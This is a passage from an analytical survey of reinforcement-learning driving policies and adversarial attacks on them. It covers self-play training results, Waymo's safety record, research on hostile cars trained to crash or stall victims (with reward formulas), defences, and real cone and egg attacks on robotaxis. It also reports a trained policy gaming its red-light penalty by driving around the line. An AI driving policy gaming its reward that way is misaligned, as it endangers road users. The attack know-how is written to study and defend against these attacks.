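Waymo keeps its training runs private, but other groups have published theirs in detail. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe a policy that learned to drive at Apple entirely by self-play, without any recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on a map, and a single network with six million weights controls all of them, from heavy trucks to pedestrians. For each one, the network computes the probability of every available action:

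π(a | W, S, A, C)

Here W is the nearby map, S is the vehicle's own state, and A holds the sizes, positions and velocities of the road users around it. C describes the vehicle and its driver, including how much the driver's reward depends on reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights. The simulator draws these weights at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No driver observes anyone else's C, so the policy has to act without knowing how careful other drivers are.

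GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 of these worlds at once on eight graphics processors, and the policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days. The team estimates the cost at under $5 per million km, so the whole run would cost less than about $8,000. Training uses PPO, the algorithm that Gleave's team used for its attackers, with an important change that discards up to 80% of the data. For each decision, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the network expected, and drops the decisions whose advantage is close to zero. Many decisions are like this because most driving is uneventful and the network soon predicts its outcome well.

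The policy beat the previous best systems on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. NuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner's team examined each one and blamed none on the policy. They judged nine unavoidable because of sensor noise or a faulty starting position, and attributed four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it and two to other drivers running red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged five of them avoidable and the policy's fault. The developers made these judgments about their own system, although replayed pedestrians are known to walk into stationary cars.

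In a longer test, GIGAFLOW's policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This result is the most impressive but the least informative about attacks, because the other drivers were also copies of the policy. KataGo looked just as secure when it played copies of itself. GIGAFLOW's policy has driven only in simulation.

### Attempts to bring self-play to real streets

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used the same method on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. They hope to run the policy in a real car there but haven't yet done so. Their networks are about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and were trained on far less driving. On CARLA's standard test routes, the better-performing designs scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW.

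Their account of the failures is more useful than the scores. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that crossed it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed, the policy had swung into the oncoming lane and driven around the end of the line. It also got stuck when it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, because both cars braked and neither gave way. In self-play, the other driver has had the same training and may well resolve the standoff, but CARLA's scripted drivers don't give way.

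Human drivers also behave differently from the copies of itself that a policy trains against in self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that maximises its reward may behave in ways that human drivers can't anticipate. A little human data seems to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests among scripted traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%, though adding three hours helped less. Training on 50,000 maps with no human data lowered the rate to 3.8%, so variety in training mattered more than human data.

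Learning only from human recordings has its own weakness. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two versions of the same network start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation drifts off the road, while the self-play version slows down and steers back to its lane. This is only one example, but it is relevant to attacks because an attacker would try to push the car into this kind of position.

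One of these policies has reached public roads. *DriveZero* (2026), by Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, covers two related systems. The first, DriveRL, learns by PPO in worlds built from recorded traffic, with up to 196,608 of them running in parallel on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. Its reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

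where h is a penalty for serious events such as a collision, d is 1 if such an event has just ended the run and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-off bonus for reaching the goal. The six q's score safety, legality and comfort between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies them, a zero on any one wipes out the credit for all six, and the policy cannot make up for tailgating by driving smoothly. A run lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds.

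DriveRL receives a list of objects, lanes and traffic lights. The second system, which shares the name DriveZero, has only cameras and learns by imitating the paths that DriveRL would take. On a benchmark that scores short planned paths, it reached 95.3 points, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. A closed-loop test in reconstructed street scenes, where its errors could build up, is a better guide to how it would drive alone in traffic, and there it completed 54.5% of the route on average.

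The Xiaomi team put DriveRL, not the camera-only system, into a small fleet of cars and let it drive on a crowded city street. Separate software for object detection, mapping and navigation supplied its input. The team trained this version with self-play because scripted and replayed traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. The road test shows that an RL policy has controlled a car in real traffic, but the team's account gives no mileage or crash rate, so readers can't judge how well it drove.

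### Post-training and the other companies

RL can also refine a policy that has already learned from human driving. NVIDIA provides a free tool for this, AlpaGym, which lets a driving model practise in the company's closed-loop simulator. Its example model, Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion weights, about 1,700 times as many as GIGAFLOW's policy. The suggested first reward is deliberately simple:

R = progress − 10 · (collision) − 5 · (leaving the road) − 0.01 · (distance from the recorded path)

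The last term keeps the policy close to what the human driver did, and developers can add other terms for any failures they notice. AlpaGym works entirely in simulation. A carmaker could put the resulting model on the road, but NVIDIA's instructions end with further simulated tests.

It is less clear whether Waymo's rivals use RL. Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, which can learn by imitation, RL or both. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Observer that the company trains its system on dangerous situations in a simulator, but she did not say in describing the training whether it uses rewards. She also said Waabi can prove mathematically that driving in the simulator is equivalent to driving in the real world, which is a very strong claim, and she did not explain what the proof covers. Waabi's trucks run on Texas highways with safety drivers on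 board, and the company plans to remove them in early 2027.

### Waymo's safety record and the freeway failures

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo runs more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, and that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. At intersections there were 15 against an expected 404. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

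The company produced these figures itself. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways and raises the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found a lower crash rate when it analyzed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

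Self-driving cars can have a low average crash rate and still repeat the same mistake, as Waymo's did on freeways without any attacker. Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into closed construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

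In November 2026, three more Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. After the ban, it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but it continues to operate on city streets.

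CBS News describes the fault behind the June recall as a failure to recognise closures. If that is right, it would explain why the validation layer did not help, since driving down a freeway that appears open violates no physical limits or traffic laws. The later incidents also followed a round of corrections, much as new versions of the ring attack beat KataGo after its developers had trained it on the old ones, although nobody was searching for the weakness in the cars.

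### False scenes and unfamiliar drivers

An attacker who wants a Waymo car to perceive something that isn't there has to deal with three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures shape, cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through fog and heavy rain. A picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van might look real in a camera image, but lidar would measure a flat panel. DriveZero uses only cameras, so it has no lidar or radar data to check the images against.

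Having several sensors helps much less when the attacker uses something real. If another car brakes hard in front of the victim, the camera, lidar and radar will all correctly detect it. Lidar and radar also cannot confirm what a sign or a hand signal means. The vision-language model that interprets them works from camera images.

Waymo's detailed maps add another check, because the car can compare what it senses with the map. But roads change, and Thirumalai gives a sudden detour and a temporary stop sign as examples of things the car must detect with its sensors. The car cannot always rely on the map when it conflicts with the sensor data, which leaves some room for an attacker who puts temporary-looking objects on the road.

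Another question is whether the policy has practised against anything like hostile driving. Waymo built its latest simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes with tornadoes, elephants, wrong-way drivers or broken-down trucks. Engineers can place other road users and control what they do, or rerun a recorded trip with a different decision by the car.

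The rare events in Waymo's simulator are not attacks on the car. A simulated wrong-way driver, for example, does not try several manoeuvres and repeat the one that confused the car, as the attackers in the robot and Go experiments did with their victims. Waymo could add an attacker that learns in this way, and may already have done so, but its description of the World Model mentions only scenes that engineers choose or generate.

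For self-play, the reward itself shows what is missing. Sisask and colleagues, following GIGAFLOW, penalise each simulated driver for hitting another vehicle by

R = −C · (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the driver's speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. A driver with C near 0 hardly minds crashing, so the policy gets plenty of practice with reckless people. But R is never positive. No driver in training gains anything from causing a collision, let alone from making someone else crash while staying clear of it.

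DriveRL makes a similar assumption when it plans ahead. Its strongest benchmark version samples up to 64 possible actions, simulates five steps of each, and departs from its usual choice only if another action scores clearly better. The simulation assumes that every other road user keeps roughly its current acceleration and rate of turn. This is a sensible approximation for ordinary traffic, but a driver who swerves on purpose would violate it.

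Finding a weakness in Waymo's driver would still be much harder than finding one in KataGo. Waymo does not publish its driver, so an outsider would have to practise on real streets, in front of cameras, at the risk of a crash. The critic might also flag the unusual encounters, and Waymo could retrain the driver before the attacker had learned much. But the June recall covered thousands of cars because they shared faulty software, and a manoeuvre that worked on one would probably have worked on the rest.

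## Hostile cars that try to make a driving policy crash

Researchers have searched for such manoeuvres in simulators, where crashes are harmless. As in the robot experiments by Gleave's team, they keep the victim's policy fixed while a second car learns by RL to make it crash. The earliest driving experiment slightly predates the robot experiments. The results are hard to interpret because driving is general-sum. A car that isn't penalised for crashing can hit almost any other car, so a successful attack may reveal little about the victim's policy.

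### Rewarding a car for hitting another

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At each step their attacker received the reward

R = 200η − d

where d is the distance between the two cars, and η is 1 if they collide and 0 otherwise. The attacker loses points for staying away, so it learns to approach the victim and hit it. Behzadan and Munir tried this on an RL driver and on Olethros, a conventional control program. The attacker needed about 890 practice episodes to learn to hit the RL driver and 470 to learn to hit Olethros. After training, it took 51 seconds on average to hit the RL driver and 22 seconds to hit Olethros.

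This reward does not depend on how the crash happens. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden object that in the examples Behzadan and Munir showed, the attacker came up behind the victim at high speed. Any driver would struggle to avoid such a crash, and the attacker would be to blame.

In their own experiment, the attacker drives in front of the victim on a straight highway. It cannot steer, brake harder than 6 m/s² or accelerate faster than 2 m/s², and in the basic test it keeps its speed between 17 and 30 m/s (about 60 to 110 km/h). It observes the victim's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the cars, and the headway h, which is the time the victim would need to cover the gap between them. Its reward rises as the victim gets closer:

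R = min(1/h, 100)

Both victims had learned to stay 2 seconds behind the car in front. A short calculation shows why that should be enough. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed v and can brake at the same rate b. The gap between them is vh. The attacker brakes and stops after v²/2b. The victim covers a distance vt during its reaction time t, then another v²/2b while braking, so it avoids the crash if

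vt + v²/2b < vh + v²/2b, which simplifies to t < h

A victim that keeps its distance therefore has 2 seconds to react, which is a long time for a computer.

One victim had learned to drive by imitation and the other by RL. While the attacker was learning, each victim faced 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes, spread over four speed ranges. The imitation driver crashed 11,227 times, in about 22% of episodes, and the RL driver crashed 16 times. All 16 crashes happened when the attacker could reach 35 m/s, faster than the traffic the RL driver had trained with. The imitation driver also crashed often at speeds it had trained on.

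The attacker exploited a fault in the imitation driver, which sped up to close the gap whenever the headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the car in front was already slowing down. In one version of the attack, the lead car slowed, accelerated away, waited until the imitation driver was accelerating hard to catch up, and then braked as hard as it could.

The imitation driver had looked safer than the RL driver in ordinary testing. Neither crashed in ten hours of simulated driving behind a lead car with scripted manoeuvres, including emergency ones, but the imitation driver never came closer than 23.8 metres, while the RL driver once came within 7.8 metres. The experiment is good evidence that ten hours of ordinary testing can miss a serious fault. It included only one driver of each type, so it only weakly supports the claim that RL makes drivers safer in general.

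On a real road, the attacker could measure most of what it needs with a radar, but getting enough practice would be difficult. At the speeds the imitation driver had trained on, the attacker needed an average of 563 episodes to cause its first crash, or about 47 hours of driving in front of the same victim.

### Which crashes count as the victim's fault

A car waiting at a red light with traffic on both sides cannot avoid being hit if a truck fails to stop behind it. Behzadan and Munir call a situation an "inevitable collision state" if a crash will follow whatever the driver does. A crash is evidence of a flaw in the policy only if a competent driver would have avoided it, so an experimenter needs some way to tell such crashes from unavoidable ones.

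One way is to restrict the attacker in advance. *ARC* (2021), which builds on the framework of Kuutti and colleagues, limits the attacker's actions so that every collision is preventable, which makes any collision the victim's mistake. This gives the clearest results, but it excludes a good deal of real bad driving, such as cutting in if the attacker is not allowed to steer.

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) allows hostile cars to cut in and examines each crash afterwards. Language models write the scenarios, which give each hostile car a sequence of positions to move to and speeds to hold, up to 60 mph. There are eight possible positions around the victim, such as front-left or directly behind. A cheaper model writes scenarios in batches of ten. If recent scenarios stop producing more or quicker crashes, a stronger model analyzes the results and suggests a change of tactics.

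They tested this in CARLA on a map of wide highways. The main target was CARLA's built-in autopilot, so the results are weak evidence about drivers trained by RL. On average, 90.8% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT, which searches the same grid of positions with a genetic algorithm, and 64.0% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator. PAFOT still caused more crashes per simulated hour (179 against 136), though its results varied more between runs.

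The test for avoidability looks at the two seconds before impact. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any moment in that period, the victim had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or the clear road ahead was longer than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

This is the distance needed to stop from speed v at a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², plus a small margin. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) it is about 32 metres. By this test, 39.8% of the autopilot's crashes in one setup were avoidable and therefore revealed a flaw. With the same method of attack, the share was 80.3% in another setup, where the victim chose its speed differently.

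Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault. The test probably labels too many crashes avoidable. Suppose the road ahead is clear for 50 metres, and one second later a car in the next lane swerves into the victim. The test labels this crash avoidable because the victim could have stopped in time if it had started braking before the swerve, even though it had no reason to brake then.

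A stricter approach asks whether some other driver would have survived. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, call a scenario φ solvable if

max J(π, φ) ≥ δ

where J is the return that policy π earns in the scenario, δ is a minimum safe score, and the maximum runs over every possible policy. Nobody can check every policy, so they use a rule-based expert driver as a guide. If the expert survives, the scenario is solvable. If it crashes, a better driver might still have escaped. The definition is also generous in one respect, because "every possible policy" includes one that changes lanes at exactly the right moment by luck. A comparison with competent drivers who can see only what the victim sees would be closer to what people mean by fault.

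In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Srinivasan, Paras and Bera trained attackers to make a victim car crash in highway-env, a simple simulator that shows the road from above. The victim had learned to drive with PPO among rule-based cars. Each car observes the positions and velocities of five nearby vehicles and can change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The attacker receives 1 point if only the victim crashes, 0.5 if both crash and −1 if only the attacker crashes.

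These rewards give the attacker a reason to protect itself, but it still earns more from a mutual crash than from no crash. Nothing prevents it from ramming a victim that has no way to escape. The paper reports that the victim's reward fell but doesn't give collision rates. Since the victim also earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, part of the fall could have come from slower driving.

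### Slowing a car down without touching it

A real attacker has good reasons to make a victim brake rather than crash. A collision endangers the attacker too, and the victim's cameras will record it. The attacker may only need to drift towards a cautious car's lane to make it stop. Stopping the car is enough to block a street, delay a competitor's robotaxis or annoy their passengers. Needless braking can also cause a crash with someone else, such as the driver behind.

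Behzadan and Munir anticipated both possibilities, although they tested only direct collisions. They propose a reward for an "induced collision", in which the victim hits something other than the attacker:

R = C_victim · η_victim − d − C_attacker · η_attacker

Each η is 1 if that car has crashed, and the two constants set how much weight the attacker gives to crashing the victim and to avoiding a crash itself. They also propose "trajectory manipulation", which uses the victim's collision avoidance to push it onto a path the attacker chooses. Better collision avoidance could make this attack more effective, because a victim that reliably moves away from danger is easier to steer.

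Some indirect evidence suggests that delays are easier to cause than crashes. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that an attacker trained simply to minimise a driver's total reward may end up reducing the driver's speed or comfort, because the reward covers those too. They consider this a defect because they want their attacker to find collisions, but it would suit someone who wants to disrupt a taxi service.

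An attacker may be able to cause a collision without aiming for one. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained a hostile car at a T-junction in a detailed city simulator. The two victims were RL drivers that received 84-by-84 colour images from a front camera. One version of the attacker earned points for collisions and for leaving the road. The researchers gave another version no points for collisions, to show that a hostile car could succeed without seeking them. In their example, the attacker learns to veer off the road while crossing the junction, and the odd sight disrupts the victims' driving, much as the contorted robot disrupted the runner. The attacker trained against only one of the victims but could be used to test both.

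### The bystander attacker

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* goes furthest in removing contact between attacker and victim. It uses neutral agents, which neither compete nor cooperate with the victim. The paper suggests that a company might mount such an attack to make a rival's cars fail.

Such an attacker doesn't know the victim's reward, so the paper builds a substitute from the ways in which the victim can fail, such as suffering damage or running out of time. The attacker's reward is a weighted sum of these:

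R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

A bystander also can't see everything that happens, so it cannot calculate these terms at each step. It does learn how the episode ended. A second network M therefore estimates a reward from each partial observation o_t, and training adjusts M to reduce

(R_final − Σ M(o_t))²

so that the estimates over an episode add up to a score for its outcome. The attacker then has a signal to learn from at every step.

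The experiments covered two driving tasks in highway-env and several battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. On the highway, three victims shared the road with three hostile cars and two other vehicles, and the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection, one victim shared the road with three hostile cars and two other vehicles, and its success rate fell from 72% to 28%. On four StarCraft maps, neutral units that did not attack the victim's army cut its win rate from at least 95% to at most 10%.

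The driving results are less clear than the StarCraft ones. A driver can fail by crashing, arriving late or driving against the traffic, and the success rates do not distinguish these failures. Three hostile cars among six or eight is also a large share. Every driver has to respond to the cars around it, so the word "bystander" fits only loosely. The box-carrying robot in Lim and Soh's experiment is a clearer case, because the person who distracted it could never reach it.

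On one StarCraft map, the attackers needed about 2 million episodes with the new reward, compared with 18 million with a conventional one. Even 2 million episodes is far more than anyone could collect in traffic.

### Attacks that need access to the car's input

Many papers on attacks against driving policies describe something no other road user could do. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) classifies more than 50 papers on RL security, recording which inputs the attacker changes and whether the attacker acts through an agent inside the environment. For this section, whether the attacker acts through such an agent matters more than whether a paper's title mentions driving.

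*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) describes an attack on autonomous driving policies that adds small errors to the victim's observations at a few well-chosen moments. The attacker chooses an action for the car, such as accelerating, then uses the victim's own network to calculate the error that will produce it. The attacker needs white-box access to the network and the ability to change its input while the car is moving. Two defences, IGCARL (Fan, Wei and colleagues) and CARRL (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*), train against this kind of attacker.

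The table sorts the studies by what the attacker controls. Some of them use attacks only for testing or training.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | A car that can steer, accelerate and brake | Indirect |
| Kuutti and colleagues | The speed of the car in front | Indirect |
| *ARC* | The car in front, limited so that crashes are preventable | Indirect |
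| Sharif and Marijan | A car at a junction | Indirect |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | A car's lane and speed | Indirect |
| *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* | Three cars with no part in the victim's task | Indirect |
| Ghazal and colleagues | The positions and speeds of nearby cars | Indirect |
| Mei and colleagues | The paths of nearby cars | Indirect |
| *Sharpening the Spear* | The victim's observations, at a few steps | Direct |
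| Fan, Wei and colleagues (IGCARL) | The victim's observations, at every step | Direct |
| Wei and colleagues (CARRL) | The victim's observations, at up to five steps | Direct |

Direct attacks on a policy's data may still be worth studying. Fan, Wei and colleagues argue that physical attacks are expensive, depend on conditions and often fail to generalise, while editing the data is a flexible way to test a policy for weaknesses. Sensors also make errors without any attacker. But a policy that tolerates small errors in its data may still be vulnerable to a hostile driver.

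### How IGCARL and CARRL perform

Both defences use the same task in the traffic simulator SUMO, which is to turn left across oncoming traffic with no signal to stop that traffic. The policy controls only the car's acceleration, based on the car's speed and heading and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. Its reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if there is a collision. The attacker's reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

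IGCARL trains the driver and the attacker together, and places two limits on what the driver may learn. With o for the true observation and o′ for the edited one, these are

Q_attacker(o, a) ≤ ε₁ and ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖² ≤ ε₂, on average

Q_attacker is the attacker's estimate of how likely an action a is to lead to a collision. The first limit keeps the driver away from actions with a high estimate when nobody is interfering. The second limit keeps the driver's response to an edited observation close to its response to the true one.

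CARRL keeps a limit of the second kind and also lets the attacker interfere at no more than five steps in an episode of up to 30, on the grounds that danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments. Because attacked steps are rare, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them.

The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision. "Best rival" is the other method in the same paper that crashed least often. The edit limit is the largest change allowed to any one entry of the observation.

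| Defence | Edit limit | PPO driver, no defence | Best rival | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | 0.01 | 58.7% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| IGCARL | 0.03 | 96.5% | 42.8% | 25.5% |
| IGCARL | 0.05 | 99.0% | 31.8% | 12.8% |
| CARRL | 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 3.7% |
| CARRL | 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 4.4% |
| CARRL | 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 38.7% |

IGCARL's abstract claims a success rate at least 27.9% higher than the best existing methods. That is the relative gain for the largest edits, where success rose from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. For the smallest edits, IGCARL did worse than an ordinary RL driver trained with a different algorithm. IGCARL also crashed more often when edits were limited to 0.03 than when they were limited to 0.05, which is odd because an attacker allowed the larger edits can also make all the smaller ones. If the same driver faced both tests, the attacker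 at 0.05 must have missed a better attack.

Without an attacker, both defended drivers completed every turn, but more slowly. IGCARL averaged 12.57 m/s, about 4% below the plain PPO driver in the same paper. CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s against 12.97, a 15% reduction that Wei and colleagues consider reasonable for the added caution. CARRL may resist attacks partly because it drives more slowly. The two defences are hard to compare because a rival method tested in both papers completed 98.5% of turns without an attacker in one and 81.7% in the other.

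Neither set of results covers a hostile car, and there is reason to doubt that they would carry over to one. The limit on π(o) − π(o′) trains the driver to react less to small changes in its input, on the assumption that the changes are false. When another car swerves, the change in the input is large and real, and the driver should react to it.

### Training and testing with hostile traffic

The more direct remedy is to retrain the driving policy against the hostile car. Srinivasan and colleagues report higher average rewards after retraining their victim among attackers, and Sharif and Marijan report noticeably fewer collisions and departures from the road. But retraining can make a policy much worse when there is no attacker. In one StarCraft test of the bystander attack, retraining raised the victim's success under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its success without an attacker from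 95% to 35%.

Other defences did little better against the bystanders. The paper describes CAMP as ineffective, but it may have helped a little at the intersection, where the victim succeeded in 44% of attacked runs with it and 28% without it. PATROL, which trains against an adversarial policy, kept the success rate at 82% in a StarCraft duel, but the rate fell to 38% after the attackers trained again.

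Mei and colleagues trace part of the problem to crashes that no driver could avoid. If every action ends in the same large penalty, the driving policy gets no information about which action was better. It may learn only that traffic is dangerous and become too cautious to drive normally. Their method, AlignADV, trains the scenario generator to favor dangerous situations that the policy can escape. It uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more probable. The rule-based expert helps decide which scenario is preferable.

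A second network predicts how likely the current driving policy is to get through each scenario without crashing, so training can focus on its weaknesses. In simulations based on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods it was compared with. It also reduced collisions and improved route completion in both ordinary and hostile traffic, so making a policy more robust does not always worsen its ordinary driving.

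Hostile traffic can also help to estimate how safe a car is. Serious crashes are so rare that a simulator reproducing ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the test and then corrects for it. If P(x) is the probability of a traffic scenario x in real life and Q(x) its probability in the test, then

crash rate = average over test runs of [crash (1 or 0) × P(x)/Q(x)]

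If a dangerous cut-in happens in one ordinary run in 10,000 and the test stages it in every second run, each resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash when estimating the real crash rate. A 2023 paper in Nature by Feng and colleagues used deep learning to decide which hostile behaviour to insert, and Ghazal and colleagues describe its method as a form of importance sampling that combines natural and adversarial traffic. The 90.8% that Ghazal and colleagues report for their own method has no such correction. It measures how well the search finds crashes, and a car's real crash rate could be very low even if the search succeeded every time.

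The correction is only as accurate as P, which describes how people normally drive. An attacker who has found a cut-in that causes a crash will use it deliberately, even if it would otherwise occur only once in 10,000 runs. The uncorrected figure is therefore closer to the truth for such an attacker, provided a real car can perform the manoeuvre.

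## Cones, signs and other objects placed in front of self-driving cars

The hostile cars in those simulations often took hundreds of practice runs or more to learn an attack, but people on real streets have stopped robotaxis with a traffic cone. A pedestrian can change what a car senses by standing in its way, putting an object in front of it or altering a sign, without accessing its computers. In the real incidents, the car usually stays stopped. Researchers have also made driving systems miss a stop sign or follow a false instruction, mostly in controlled tests.

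### Cones on the hood

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel drew attention for putting traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a campaign against the expansion of both services, which California regulators were about to consider. An NPR reporter watched two activists put a cone on a car. The car's side lights began flashing orange, and it would not move until someone removed the cone (NPR, reposted by RallyPoint, 2023).

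Fortune (2023) reported that the activists checked that the car was empty and told viewers of their video to do the same. That spared passengers, but a stopped car can hold up everyone behind it. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), the city's fire department had logged more than 60 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022, and stalled cars had sometimes kept emergency crews from doing their jobs. Safe Street Rebel gave this kind of obstruction as a reason for its protest, although the protest also obstructed streets by stopping cars.

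Mission Local explains that the cars treated a cone as a sign of an emergency. Engineers may have written that response as a rule, or the car may have learned it, and an onlooker couldn't tell which. Stopping is also sensible when an unexplained object lands on the hood, so the robotaxi probably did what its designers wanted, unlike the simulated runner that mistakenly fell over when faced with a contorted opponent. The protest is therefore poor evidence about policies trained by RL, but it fits the warning from Gleave's team that people can exploit even a good driver if it is cautious.

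### Thirty egg attacks in Denver

Cones could still trap a self-driving car in 2026. Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver in September, and by late November it had counted at least 30 attacks that it attributed to one man. According to a police report cited in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), the man stopped his Toyota in front of a Waymo, placed cones from his trunk around it so that it couldn't leave, and threw eggs at it. He sometimes drove off with the cones still in place, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. At least one of the cars had a rider, Jeff Hunley, who filmed the attack. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* quotes him as saying that he felt safe and doubted the man had noticed him.

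The eggs did no permanent damage, but Waymo had to take the cars out of service for cleaning. Jalopnik puts the total bill at about $2,000. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, gives $800 to $2,000 per car, or at least $24,000 if all 30 needed cleaning. Prosecutors declined to file charges, reasoning that there was no crime without damage. Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still looking into the matter in early December.

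The cars' cameras did not deter the attacker. The police had photos and video of him and had traced his Toyota to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers, but they had not identified him.

### Riders who could not drive away

Stopping a self-driving car is more serious when someone is inside. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco screamed at a Waymo carrying three people, punched its windows, tried to lift it and threatened to kill the riders. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that the attack lasted about six minutes. Waymo's support staff told the riders that they would not direct the car away while someone stood close to it, and its software does not let riders take the wheel. Bystanders eventually distracted the man by cheering him on, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away.

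The attacker stopped this car without deceiving it. The car detected a person and did not drive at him, which protected the attacker but left the riders stuck. A human driver would probably have pulled away. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) raises the question of whether the car should have pulled away too, even at the risk of hitting him or a pedestrian. If Waymo allowed that, the car would need to distinguish an attacker from a drunk or frightened pedestrian, and an error could kill someone.

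In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo to harass Amina Green, who was riding in it, and another man disabled an occupied car by covering its sensors. In August 2025, prosecutors charged a man with vandalising several Waymos. According to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, they allege that he put a cone on one car's sensors and later caved in the windshield of another while a passenger was inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another case, reported in July 2026, in which vandalism left a rider helpless.

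Some riders don't blame the car. Green still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing service. When five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, he said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet. Waymo calls such attacks rare, and these accounts don't show how often they happen.

### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

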